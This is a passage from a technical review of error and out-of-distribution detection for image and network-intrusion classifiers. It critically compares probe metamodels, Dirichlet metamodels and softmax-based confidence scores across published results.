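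The paper concludes that probes do better "in noisy settings and/or out-of-domain scenarios", but its figures support this only for noisy settings. In the clean mixed pool, the boosted probes tied with the softmax score, so unknown classes alone gave them no advantage.

With noisy labels, about four fifths of the images to flag in the mixed pool are from unknown classes. Removing the contribution of the misclassified images leaves an AUROC for unknown images against correct predictions of about 0.72 for the softmax score and 0.83 for boosted probes. The metamodel thus transferred well to unknown classes even though it was trained without any, whereas the previous section showed that such transfer can also fail.

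### Why label noise damages the softmax score

Random label noise does not have to harm the softmax score. If an image has probability pₖ of belonging to class k, its noisy label is k with probability 0.7pₖ + (0.3/9)(1 − pₖ), or about 0.03 + 0.67pₖ. A classifier that learned these probabilities exactly would be less confident on every image than one that learned pₖ exactly, but it would predict the same classes and rank images in the same order by maximum probability.

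The drop to 77.4% accuracy shows that the ResNet did not learn them exactly. Large networks can memorise wrong labels, and a new image that resembles a mislabelled one may get a confident wrong answer. Chen and colleagues call the noisy condition a proxy for harder tasks with higher error rates, but a hard task with correct labels has no wrong labels to memorise. The probes' advantage under noise therefore may not carry over to a classifier that is inaccurate for other reasons.

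Later work supports the idea that memorisation harms the output more than the hidden layers. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on partly random labels until most of the networks fitted those labels almost perfectly. They then classified new images using only the hidden layers' activations. For each class, their probe finds the main directions of the activations that the class's training images produce. It assigns a new image to the class whose directions make the smallest angle with that image's activations. The probe uses the same corrupted labels as the network, as in the noisy/noisy condition.

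For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best layer's probe compared with the network as follows:

| Labels actually wrong | Probe's accuracy relative to the network's |
|---|---|
| 18% | 0.4% lower |
| 36% | 20% higher |
| 54% | 67% higher |
| 72% | 119% higher |

The noise level that Chen and colleagues used falls between the first two rows, where the advantage is only beginning to appear. Leaving aside fully random labels, the first row was the only case across eight combinations of network and dataset in which no layer beat the network. Ketha and Ramaswamy generally left out the usual safeguards against memorisation, such as early stopping, so their networks probably memorised more than a normally trained one would. They measured how well a probe classifies, not whether it can detect the network's errors.

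### Which layers the metamodel relied on

Chen and colleagues ranked the entries of the probe vector by how much each contributed to the boosted trees, to see where the gain came from. With clean labels, the top entries included the scores in layers 16 and 17 for the predicted class and the runner-up. The maximum probability and the margin use nearly the same information, which fits the tie at 0.91.

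In the noisy/clean condition, the predicted class's scores in layers 6, 8, 10 and 11 also ranked fairly high. This suggests that the metamodel uses whether earlier layers already gave the final answer a high score. In the noisy/noisy condition, however, the prominent entries again came from the last two layers, for the three classes that the ResNet ranked least likely. The noisy metamodels were almost equally accurate, so a shift towards earlier layers does not seem necessary for the gain.

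Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the metamodel's ability to draw on all the probes, but this is a conjecture. An importance ranking shows which entries the trees used, and when many entries carry overlapping information, the trees may use one set where another would have worked as well. Training a metamodel on only the last two layers' probes would test the conjecture directly, by showing how much of the gain from 0.80 to 0.88 disappears.

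Research on where networks store wrong labels partly supports the depth explanation. In *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* (2019), linear probes on networks that had memorised noise got worse only in the last block, except with 80% uniform noise, when they got worse in every block. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) measures how often a mislabelled image's activations lie closer to the centre of its wrong class than to that of its true class. In representative networks, this happened for nearly all mislabelled images in the deepest block. One architecture, MobileNetV2, did not follow the pattern, and the paper declines to claim that the pattern holds for all networks.

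*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) found, by contrast, that the layers responsible for memorising unusual examples are generally not the last ones, using tests that included resetting individual layers to earlier stages of training. Often only a handful of neurons are responsible. These findings can be compatible, because a few memorising neurons in a middle layer would distort the activations of every layer after it, and the damage would then be most visible at the end of the network.

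### A fixed threshold when unknown classes arrive

People who set a threshold on known classes usually keep it when inputs from unknown classes appear. Chen and colleagues simulated this in the noisy/noisy condition. For each detector, they chose the threshold that accepts 70% of the correct predictions, about 0.59 for the boosted probes and 0.51 for the softmax score, then added the CIFAR-100 images. Precision, the share of accepted predictions that are correct, fell from 0.95 to about 0.71 for the boosted probes and from 0.87 to about 0.54 for the softmax score. Recall stayed at 0.70 because no prediction for an image from an unknown class can be correct.

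Since the sizes of the test sets are known, these figures can be turned into approximate counts:

| Accepted predictions | Boosted probes | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|
| Known class, correct | 5,420 | 5,420 |
| Known class, wrong | 290 | 810 |
| Unknown class | 1,900 | 3,800 |

The metamodel accepts about 19% of the unknown images, half as many as the softmax score. Chen and colleagues describe its smaller loss of precision as a form of robustness. The size of the loss depends heavily on the pool, in which half the images come from unknown classes. With 1,000 unknown images instead of 10,000, and the same acceptance rates, precision would be about 0.92 for the metamodel and 0.82 for the softmax score, a loss of only 0.03 and 0.05. For a user who expects unknown inputs to be rare, the difference between the two methods on known classes matters more.

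### The price of the held-out images

The ResNet reaches 90.4% accuracy after training on 30,000 images, or about 960 errors on the test set. The same design trained on all 50,000 images reaches 92.5%, or about 750 errors. Every method in the AUROC table, including the softmax score, uses the classifier trained on 30,000 images.

A user who doesn't want a metamodel can instead train the classifier on the extra images as well and use its softmax score. With clean labels this is clearly the better choice, because the metamodel ranks no better and withholding images for it lowers the classifier's accuracy by up to two percentage points. The loss due to the metamodel may be smaller, since half of the 20,000 withheld images went to tuning, and a user may need some of those anyway.

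With noisy labels, it is unclear whether the metamodel would beat a fair baseline. In the noisy/noisy condition, that baseline would get 10,000 more images, with 30% of their labels wrong. These images seem unlikely to close a gap of 0.14 in AUROC, but they would also raise accuracy, and the user cares about how many errors remain among the accepted predictions. In the noisy/clean condition, the baseline should be stronger still, since anyone with 10,000 correct labels could first use them to retrain the classifier's last layer or the whole network. The AUROC table includes neither baseline.

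### Later probes and error detectors

The next section covers a newer design that has the probe metamodel as a baseline, and a later section covers probes on language models. Researchers have recently looked for useful internal signals in image classifiers, mostly without label noise, and none of the studies below repeats the comparison with noisy labels.

*Vertical Fusion* (2026) fitted probes to each layer of DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. When the last layer's probe misclassified an image, at least one of the 11 earlier layers' probes was right 18% to 76% of the time, depending on the dataset. Chance accounts for an unknown part of these correct answers. Eleven independent random guesses would include the right answer 69% of the time among ten classes and 10% of the time among a hundred. The reported rates are also higher for datasets with fewer classes. To use the earlier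 layers, a detector would still need a way to identify which one is right for each image.

More accurate probes do not always make a better error detector. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that adding a hidden layer to the probes made them more accurate on corrupted CIFAR images. Chen and colleagues had seen a similar improvement in their probes at many of the earlier layers, but the metamodels built on those probes performed no better.

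In *Probing Network Decisions*, Joung, Lee and Choi (2025) trained a small network on a classifier's last hidden layer to predict whether the classifier is right. It reached an AUROC of 0.84 on CIFAR-10, but this result is hard to judge because they give no AUROC for the softmax score. The predictions the network flagged as wrong had lower maximum probability and higher entropy than the rest, so it may largely have relearned the softmax score.

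Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, does compare with the softmax score and reports a mean AUROC of 0.79 against 0.51 on CIFAR-10. The three training runs behind the 0.79 scored 0.50, 0.91 and 0.96, so one was at chance. The softmax result is harder to explain, because 0.51 is also chance level, while the clean ResNet above reached 0.91 on the same dataset and Hendrycks and Gimpel reported 0.93. An ensemble of three networks also averaged no better than chance. A fault in the evaluation seems more likely than a 94% accurate classifier whose confidence carries no information, so the reported advantage deserves little weight.

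*MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the image itself to a second network, which is trained on held-out data to predict whether the base classifier is right. The paper reports higher accuracy among accepted CIFAR-10 predictions than the softmax score achieves, and higher still when the two are combined. However, the base classifier is right on only 64.08% of the test images, so if a detector accepts 70% of them, accuracy among those can be at most 64.08/70, or 91.54%. The metamodel's reported 91.51% would require an almost perfect ranking, and the combination's 92.54% is impossible. On CIFAR-100, two of the baselines, an energy-based score and a method that estimates feature density, exceed the same kind of limit. Unless these results are corrected, they are not evidence that the metamodel helps.

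#### A small gain that depends on the baseline

The most careful recent test is Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. Their detector uses only the last hidden layer. It removes the main directions of variation, on the assumption that the softmax output already reflects them, and keeps the residual. It then measures the distance from the new image's residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. After converting this distance and the maximum softmax probability to percentiles s_r and s_m, both high for typical correct predictions, it computes

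S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

Shin and Kim's method is a white-box metamodel with a single fitted parameter, w, which they choose on labelled validation images. They call it training-free because no network needs further training. Fitting only one parameter leaves little room for error. In 385 tests on altered or unusual images, with five networks trained on ImageNet, the method's AUROC was never more than 0.0002 below the softmax score's.

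The gains are small too, and they grow as the softmax score gets weaker:

| Network | Softmax AUROC | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.855 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.858 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.841 |

Differences between architectures could produce this pattern, so Shin and Kim also compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in the last stage of training. The version with the weaker softmax score gained 0.0042 on average, and the other gained 0.0008. This agrees with the ResNet results, where probes did not improve on a softmax score of 0.91 but improved on one of 0.74 by 0.14.

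Combining the residual with the softmax score can help very little even when the softmax score is weak. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, two convolutional networks had softmax AUROCs of only 0.79, yet adding the residual raised them by just 0.004 and 0.001. The gains were small because the residual alone detected these networks' errors poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.56, compared with 0.75 in a vision transformer. The method ignores all earlier layers, so these results don't show whether probes there would have found more.

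## A Dirichlet metamodel tested on unknown data and on misclassification

The probe metamodel of Chen and colleagues returns a single number, so a low score can mean that an image resembles two known classes or that it resembles none. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* (Shen, Bu and colleagues, 2022) describes a metamodel whose output distinguishes these cases. The metamodel detected out-of-distribution images much better than the softmax score did, but on CIFAR-100 its AUROC for detecting errors was lower than the softmax score's.

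### A distribution over class probabilities

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty in the data. If a photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell whether it shows a cat or a dog, more training examples will not remove the uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. It should be high for inputs unlike the training data and shrink as the training set grows. A softmax output that splits the probability evenly among three classes is consistent with either kind.

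The metamodel returns a Dirichlet distribution over vectors of class probabilities π = (π₁, …, π_K), rather than a single vector. The distribution has a positive parameter α_c for each class and a density proportional to the product of the terms π_c^(α_c − 1). The mean probability of class c is m_c = α_c / α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters, called the precision. This is unrelated to the precision in a precision-recall curve. The standard deviation of π_c is √(m_c(1 − m_c) / (α₀ + 1)), so a higher precision keeps the probabilities closer to their means.

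The parameters (2, 2, 2) and (20, 20, 20) give the same mean but very different spreads:

| | (2, 2, 2) | (20, 20, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of each class | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Entropy of the mean (nats) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Precision | 6 | 60 |
| Standard deviation of each probability | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Average entropy (nats) | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.149 | 0.016 |

The average entropy, the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty, is computed by drawing many probability vectors from the Dirichlet and averaging their entropies. The mutual information is the entropy of the mean vector minus that average. It measures how much the draws differ, and Shen and colleagues use it to measure epistemic uncertainty.

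Any confidence score computed from the mean is the same in both columns. But under (20, 20, 20), the three classes are almost certainly about equally likely, which suits an ambiguous image of a familiar kind. Under (2, 2, 2), one class could be far more likely than the others, which suits an image unlike any in the training data. The mutual information is nine times as high for (2, 2, 2), so a detector based on it would flag the unfamiliar image first.

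### Layer heads and the training objective

Shen and colleagues freeze the base classifier and attach a small network, called a head, to each of a few of its layers. Each head has several fully connected layers with nonlinear functions between them, though they call the heads linear. A head reduces its layer's activations to one number per class. A final layer combines the numbers from all heads into one output g_c per class, and the Dirichlet parameters are α_c = exp(g_c).

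The mean α_c / α₀ is therefore the softmax of the outputs, and the precision α₀ is the softmax's denominator. Adding 2.3 to every output changes the α values from (2, 2, 2) to about (20, 20, 20). This leaves the softmax unchanged but raises the precision from 6 to about 60, so the precision contains information that ordinary class probabilities lack.

Unlike the metamodel of Chen and colleagues, this one learns from the class labels, which makes it a second classifier with its own predictions. It needs no record of failures, so Shen and colleagues could train it on the same images as the base classifier. For an image with label y, training maximises

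ψ(α_y) − ψ(α₀) − λ KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large values. The difference ψ(α_y) − ψ(α₀) is the average of ln π_y over the Dirichlet. It is highest when the distribution is concentrated on vectors that give the correct class a probability near 1. The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution is from the flat Dirichlet, under which all probability vectors are equally likely. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

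The value of λ determines which of the two Dirichlets in the table has the better objective. Whichever of the three classes is correct, the average of ln π_y is −1.28 for (2, 2, 2) and −1.12 for (20, 20, 20), and the divergences are 0.24 and 2.24. With λ = 0.1, which Shen and colleagues used for the handwritten digits of MNIST, the objective is −1.31 for the flatter distribution and −1.34 for the concentrated one, so the flatter one is better. With λ = 0.001, their setting for both CIFAR datasets, the values are −1.28 and −1.12, so the concentrated one is better.

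The training objective has no term for unfamiliar images, so their precision may or may not be low, depending on how the heads happen to respond to activations that did not occur in training.

### Stopping on corrupted images

Shen and colleagues set aside 20% of the training images as validation images, which they used to decide when to stop training the metamodel. They found that the common practice of stopping when the validation loss is lowest worked poorly for uncertainty. For out-of-distribution detection, they instead made corrupted copies of the validation images by permuting pixels, blurring and rescaling the contrast, and stopped when the metamodel best separated the copies from the originals. For error detection, they stopped when it best separated right from wrong predictions on the validation images.

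The results on the two tasks therefore come from one design with two stopping rules. A single trained metamodel may not achieve both results.

### Results on out-of-distribution images

Each test mixes the 10,000 original test images of a CIFAR dataset with 10,000 images from another source. The detector should flag the images from the other source and accept the original test images, including those the classifier gets wrong, as in open-set rejection. The other sources are house numbers (SVHN), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), classrooms (LSUN), assorted objects (Tiny ImageNet) and corrupted copies of the CIFAR test images. The table gives AUROC, averaged over five runs.

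| Method | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | LSUN | Tiny ImageNet | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Base classifier trained on CIFAR-10* | | | | | |
| Base classifier, entropy | 0.864 | 0.908 | 0.890 | 0.875 | 0.859 |
| White-box metamodel of Chen and colleagues | 0.969 | 0.952 | 0.893 | 0.889 | 0.964 |
| Dirichlet metamodel, entropy of the mean | 0.963 | 0.890 | 0.896 | 0.894 | 0.959 |
| Dirichlet metamodel, mutual information | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.952 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
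| *Base classifier trained on CIFAR-100* | | | | | |
| Base classifier, entropy | 0.762 | 0.778 | 0.801 | 0.797 | 0.658 |
| White-box metamodel of Chen and colleagues | 0.890 | 0.824 | 0.805 | 0.790 | 0.831 |
| Dirichlet metamodel, entropy of the mean | 0.926 | 0.808 | 0.811 | 0.849 | 0.856 |
| Dirichlet metamodel, mutual information | 0.943 | 0.844 | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.908 |

The column for corrupted images is not an independent test of the metamodel, because Shen and colleagues made those images with the same three alterations that they used to decide when to stop training. The metamodel never trained on altered images, but they chose its final weights by how well those weights detected such alterations, an advantage the other methods did not have.

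Without that column, the Dirichlet metamodel still leads clearly. On CIFAR-10, its average AUROC over the other four sources is 0.98, compared with 0.88 for the base classifier's entropy and 0.93 for the white-box metamodel. On CIFAR-100, the averages are 0.87, 0.78 and 0.83, in the same order. Some of the individual gains are uncertain. On LSUN with CIFAR-100, for example, the Dirichlet metamodel leads the base classifier by 0.018, but the error bar on its AUROC is 0.047.

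On CIFAR-10, most of the advantage comes from the spread of the Dirichlet. The entropy of the mean, which ignores the spread, did worse than the base classifier's entropy on Fashion-MNIST and barely better on LSUN. On CIFAR-100, much of the advantage comes from the mean alone.

Tiny ImageNet includes cats and dogs, which are also classes in CIFAR-10. An AUROC of 0.981 on this dataset means that the metamodel assigned higher uncertainty to nearly all of its images, including those of known classes. The metamodel must have responded partly to differences between the collections, perhaps to traces left by resizing the images to 32 by 32 pixels. The result is a success at out-of-distribution detection as the paper defines it, but it is weaker evidence that the metamodel would detect a new class of object photographed and processed in the same way as the training data.

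#### Taking the design apart

Shen and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time and repeated the CIFAR-10 tests. The last column shows the average over the four sources other than the corrupted images.

| Version | Score used | SVHN | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base classifier | entropy | 0.864 | 0.88 |
| Base classifier, last layer retrained | entropy | 0.930 | 0.91 |
| Dirichlet metamodel on the last layer only | mutual information | 0.906 | 0.90 |
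| Several layers, no Dirichlet | entropy | 0.942 | 0.92 |
| Full metamodel, 10% of the training data | mutual information | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| Full metamodel | mutual information | 1.000 | 0.98 |

The second row is a control that uses only a retrained last layer and the stopping rule based on corrupted images, with no heads on earlier layers and no Dirichlet. These two changes alone raised AUROC on house numbers from 0.864 to 0.930.

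Using the Dirichlet with only the last layer did no better than this control, and using several layers without the Dirichlet did only slightly better. Only the combination produced the large gain. One possible explanation is that early layers respond differently to unfamiliar images, but an output without a precision cannot represent the difference. The last-layer version also replaced the nonlinear heads with a single linear layer, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of using several layers.

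Training the metamodel on a tenth of the data hardly affected the mutual information. The metamodel for CIFAR-10 took about a minute to train on one graphics card.

The estimated benefit of the Dirichlet objective was smaller in a transfer experiment. Shen and colleagues attached the metamodel to a network trained on ImageNet and taught it to classify CIFAR-10 images, once with the Dirichlet objective and once with ordinary cross-entropy loss. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 86.6% and 86.3%. In detecting Fashion-MNIST images, the Dirichlet version's mutual information scored 0.908, and the cross-entropy version's entropy scored 0.850. On a second dataset, STL10, these scores were 0.902 and 0.889, but the entropy of the Dirichlet's mean scored higher than both, at 0.918.

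### Results on misclassified images

For error detection, Shen and colleagues used only the entropy and the maximum probability of the Dirichlet's mean. The table also includes LULA, which adds hidden units to a trained network to adjust its uncertainty and needs out-of-distribution images for tuning.

| Method | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 precision-recall area | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 precision-recall area |
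|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base classifier, entropy | 0.921 | 0.475 | 0.872 | 0.670 |
| Base classifier, maximum probability | 0.921 | 0.466 | 0.868 | 0.657 |
| White-box metamodel of Chen and colleagues | 0.902 | 0.457 | 0.803 | 0.525 |
| LULA | 0.945 | 0.473 | 0.875 | 0.660 |
| Dirichlet metamodel, entropy | 0.911 | 0.500 | 0.834 | 0.663 |
| Dirichlet metamodel, maximum probability | 0.922 | 0.542 | 0.858 | 0.682 |

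On CIFAR-100, the Dirichlet metamodel detects misclassifications with a best AUROC of 0.858, below the 0.872 of the base classifier's entropy, which needs no second model. On CIFAR-10 the two tie. The white-box metamodel shows the same reversal more strongly. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, it beat the base classifier's entropy by 0.128 at detecting images of house numbers but lost to it by 0.069 at detecting errors, the task it is trained for.

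A later paper by the same six researchers and one new co-author helps to explain the reversal. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derived the Dirichlet parameters that are optimal under this objective when training data are unlimited:

α_c = 1 + p_c / λ

Here p_c is the true probability of class c for the image. Since the p_c sum to one, the ideal precision is K + 1/λ. With the CIFAR settings, this is 1,010 for 10 classes and 1,100 for 100 classes. It is the same for every known image, however ambiguous.

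An ideally trained metamodel's precision therefore contains no information about which known images it will misclassify. That information is all in the mean, which estimates the same class probabilities as the base classifier's softmax. The metamodel estimates them from the same training images, using a much simpler network on top of frozen layers, so there is little reason to expect it to rank images by risk of error better than the softmax does. For images from outside the training data, the formula sets no target. If unusual activations produce low outputs, the precision drops, which gives the metamodel a signal that the softmax lacks. A real metamodel only approximates the ideal, so its precision may still help predict errors, but the 2022 tables don't include a test of this.

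### Whose errors each method has to find

The AUROC figures for error detection are not strictly comparable. Shen and colleagues scored the Dirichlet metamodel on detecting errors in its own predictions, and the base classifier on detecting errors in the base classifier's predictions. The methods may therefore face different sets of errors, a problem with AUROC that Kim and colleagues pointed out. The 2022 paper doesn't report the metamodels' accuracy in this test, so a reader can't tell how large the effect is or which method it favours.

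The effect on the area under the precision-recall curve is easier to predict. This area rises with the share of errors, so a less accurate metamodel could score higher without ranking errors any better.

The 2024 paper includes such a case. On CIFAR-100 it compares Belief Matching, which trains a whole network with the same Dirichlet objective, with a network that learns to reproduce the predictions of 100 others. Both use the maximum probability to find their own errors:

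| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Precision-recall area (random level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief Matching | 54.3% | 0.826 | 0.769 (0.457) |
| Network that reproduces 100 others | 65.4% | 0.857 | 0.732 (0.346) |

Belief Matching has lower accuracy and AUROC but a larger precision-recall area, because it makes more errors. The Dirichlet metamodel's lead in precision-recall area in 2022 may have the same cause. On CIFAR-100 the lead is small, 0.682 against the base classifier's 0.670, which has an error bar of 0.012. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.542 against 0.475. That gap is too large to be explained by variation between runs, but it could still reflect a difference in accuracy.

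A fair test would keep the base classifier's predictions fixed, count its errors, and rank each prediction by the mean probability that the Dirichlet metamodel gives to the class the base classifier chose. This would also match the purpose of the method, which is to add a warning signal to an existing classifier without changing its predictions.

### Does the precision measure a lack of knowledge?

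Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman have questioned whether this kind of training can measure epistemic uncertainty at all. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), they argued that the usual loss functions do not reward a model for representing this uncertainty faithfully. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), they concluded that there seems to be no loss function that does, because training compares a distribution over probabilities with a single observed label.

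Shen and colleagues (2024) dispute two of the proofs in the first of these papers and consider the second paper's result to have limited applicability. But their own formula supports a stronger version of the first criticism. The ideal precision K + 1/λ does not depend on the size of the training set, so the mutual information for known images never falls to zero, however many examples the model has seen. By definition, epistemic uncertainty should fall to zero as the training set grows. When the researchers trained several such models on increasing amounts of data, accuracy rose while the mutual information stayed almost constant.

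The measure of aleatoric uncertainty has a similar flaw, since it depends on λ. For a digit that could only be a 7, the ideal parameters at λ = 0.1 are 11 for that class and 1 for each of the other nine, which gives the class a mean probability of only 0.55. At λ = 0.001 the mean would be 0.99, even though the digit is no less ambiguous.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) finds that the learned distribution generally does not match a reference distribution, the spread of predictions that would result from retraining a model on fresh samples of data.

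The AUROC of 1.000 on house numbers stands despite these criticisms, since AUROC requires only that unfamiliar images rank above familiar ones. But the criticisms undermine the explanation that the metamodel succeeds because it measures what the classifier does not know. The 2024 paper instead describes these methods as energy-based detectors. The energy of an output is minus the logarithm of Σ exp(g_c), which here is minus the logarithm of the precision. Training fixes the precision at one level for known images, and detection works if other images have lower precision. Two further experiments fit this account. On CIFAR-10, smaller values of λ, which raise the precision level for known images, improved the detection of out-of-distribution images. Replacing the objective with a simple squared error that had almost the same target gave comparable results.

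The 2022 comparison is missing a baseline, the energy computed from the base classifier's own logits, which requires no second model. The comparison includes only the entropy and the maximum probability, which both discard the energy. Ordinary training does not hold the energy of known images at a fixed level, so the metamodel may well do better than this baseline, but its lead over the best available confidence score is probably smaller than its lead over entropy.

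The objective alone does not explain the strong results either. Belief Matching uses the same objective, but in the 2022 experiments it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.917 on CIFAR-10 and 0.749 on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.000 and 0.943 for the metamodel. The 2024 paper reports 0.975 and 0.715 for Belief Matching with other networks. It lists the Dirichlet metamodel among the methods that share this objective but does not retest it.

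Its proposed remedy is the network that reproduces 100 others. The researchers train each of the 100 on a different random 80% of the data, then train a single Dirichlet network to match the spread of their predictions. The mutual information then falls as the training set grows, as epistemic uncertainty should. This requires training 100 classifiers, whereas the original metamodel was appealing because it needed only one, already trained.

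## Network intrusion detection: metamodels against confidence and entropy

On image classifiers trained with clean labels, metamodels were little or no better than the softmax score at detecting errors. Tran and colleagues report a larger advantage on network traffic. On two datasets, they compared three metamodels with the margin and the entropy, using a classifier that labels each packet as benign or as a particular attack. Every metamodel detected errors better than both scores on both datasets. On the larger dataset, every metamodel also had a higher AUROC than the scores for unknown attacks, but caught fewer of them at a 5% false alarm rate.

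*Uncertainty-Quantified Neurosymbolic AI for Open Set Recognition in Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) introduced ODXU, the system that includes the classifier. The comparison dates from June 2025. In September, Tran, Sander and colleagues explained more fully how they trained the metamodels in *Neurosymbolic AI Transfer Learning Improves Network Intrusion Detection* (2025). They reported the same figures for the smaller dataset, so the September results are not an independent replication.

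### From payload bytes to a tree ensemble

ODXU processes a packet in stages, and its developers train each stage separately:

1. A tool called Payload-Byte discards the packet's headers and turns its contents into a list of 1,500 numbers, one per byte.
2. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns to reduce the 1,500 numbers to 12.
3. The developers remove the reconstructing half, attach a clustering layer and train the encoder further, so that packets form separate groups that match the known classes.
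4. XGBoost, a gradient-boosting algorithm built on decision trees, learns to predict the class from the 12 numbers.

The final classifier is therefore a tree ensemble, not a neural network. It still returns a probability for each class, so the margin and the entropy can be computed in the same way. The developers call the system "neurosymbolic" because a decision tree can be read as a set of if-then rules.

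The third stage minimises a sum of three losses. One pulls each packet towards the cluster it already fits best, one pushes the cluster centres apart, and one is the usual classification loss, which needs class labels. Bizzarri, Yu and colleagues introduced this sum for a related system in *Neuro-symbolic Integration for Open Set Recognition in Network Intrusion Detection* and tested every combination of its parts. They report the best average AUROC, 99.28%, for the full sum, but the four results in that row of their table average 99.18%, slightly below the 99.27% for the classification loss alone. The class labels thus seem to account for most of the performance. Training an encoder this way does little to preserve features that would distinguish an attack absent from its training data.

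Tran and colleagues used two datasets. CIC-IDS-2017 contains simulated traffic in 15 classes, one benign and 14 attacks. Its class counts add up to about 6.6 million packets, a million fewer than the stated total. ACI-IoT-2023 has about 630,000 packets from a network of connected devices, 95% of them benign, and nine kinds of attack. After the developers removed some packets from the most common classes, ODXU classified 96.9% of test packets correctly on CIC-IDS-2017 and 98.3% on ACI-IoT-2023.

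For the uncertainty tests, the developers removed one kind of attack, made benign packets and known attacks equally common, and retrained the system. They don't report the accuracy of the retrained classifiers, so any error rate for them is an estimate.

The encoder was trained on half of the known traffic and XGBoost on a quarter, and the metamodels' examples came from the last quarter. XGBoost was not trained on those examples, as a metamodel requires. But a user who relied on the margin instead of a metamodel could train XGBoost on both quarters, doubling its training data. Neither 2025 paper includes that baseline.

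### What the three metamodels receive

Each metamodel is a two-class model that predicts whether XGBoost is wrong. All three receive the 12 features that XGBoost receives, with different additions:

| Metamodel | Added to the 12 features |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | class probabilities in descending order, and the margin |
| SHAP | 12 SHAP values for the predicted class |
| Information gain | class probabilities in descending order, and 12 gain values |

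A SHAP value (short for Shapley Additive Explanations) is one feature's contribution to one prediction. If I is the set of features and b(S) is the classifier's output when only the features in S are available, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (|I| − |S| − 1)! / |I|!] × [b(S ∪ {i}) − b(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. The formula averages the change that feature i makes over all the orders in which the features could be added.

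Suppose there are two features, and the output for the predicted class is 0.2 with neither of them, 0.6 with only feature 1, 0.3 with only feature 2 and 0.9 with both. Feature 1 adds 0.4 when it is added first and 0.6 when it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.5. Feature 2 adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9. The values differ from packet to packet, so a metamodel could learn, for instance, that predictions that depend on only one feature are often wrong.

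Information gain measures how useful a feature was while XGBoost was building its trees. Each time the algorithm splits the training packets into a left and a right group, it computes

gain = ½ [G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)² / (H_L + H_R + λ)] − γ

Here G is the sum of the loss's first derivatives over the packets in a group, H is the sum of its second derivatives, and λ and γ are constants that discourage complicated trees. For example, eight packets, four from each of two classes, might all have a current probability of 0.5. Each then has a first derivative of +0.5 or −0.5, depending on its class, and a second derivative of 0.25. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, a split that separates the classes perfectly has a gain of 2, and a split that puts two packets of each class on each side has a gain of 0.

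Adding up the gains of all splits that use a feature gives one number for that feature, which describes the trained classifier, not any particular packet. Tran and colleagues copy the same 12 numbers into every packet's record, so these numbers cannot help separate wrong predictions from correct ones. A decision tree cannot split on a constant column, and in a linear model or a neural network such a column only adds a constant offset.

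Without those constants, the information-gain metamodel's inputs are the 12 features and the sorted probabilities. The probability metamodel has the same inputs plus the margin, which can be computed from the probabilities. The two metamodels therefore have the same information, and any difference between their results comes from how the models happened to fit. That difference roughly indicates how much two metamodels' results can differ when neither has better information.

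XGBoost computes its output from the 12 features alone, so the probabilities and the SHAP values are functions of those features. A metamodel with unlimited training data could learn these functions, so adding the probabilities and SHAP values to its input can only make errors easier to predict from a limited number of examples. The margin and the entropy depend only on the probabilities, so the 12 features give all three metamodels information that these two scores lack. A metamodel given only the 12 features and another given only the probabilities would show which part of the input produces the gain, but neither 2025 paper tests them.

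### Five correct predictions for every error

The developers' first attempt to train a metamodel failed. They simply split the reserved predictions into a training set and a test set, and the metamodel rated nearly every prediction as highly certain. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's high accuracy. At 96.9% accuracy, the classifier makes 31 correct predictions for each wrong one, so a metamodel that labels every prediction "correct" is right 96.9% of the time.

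To reduce the imbalance between correct predictions and errors, they kept all the errors but only five correct predictions for each error, a ratio they found by experiment. Out of 10,000 predictions with 310 errors, this keeps 1,550 of the 9,690 correct ones and discards the other 84%.

It is less clear why this should improve the detection of errors. If a prediction has a true error probability q, and a share k of the correct predictions remains, the error probability among similar examples in the reduced set is

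q′ = q / (q + k(1 − q))

With k = 0.16, a true probability of 0.05 becomes 0.25, and 0.20 becomes 0.61. Since q′ always rises with q, a metamodel that learned either probability perfectly would rank the packets identically and have the same AUROC. Before the change, a metamodel that rated every prediction as more likely right than wrong may have been correct, and it could still have ranked the predictions well.

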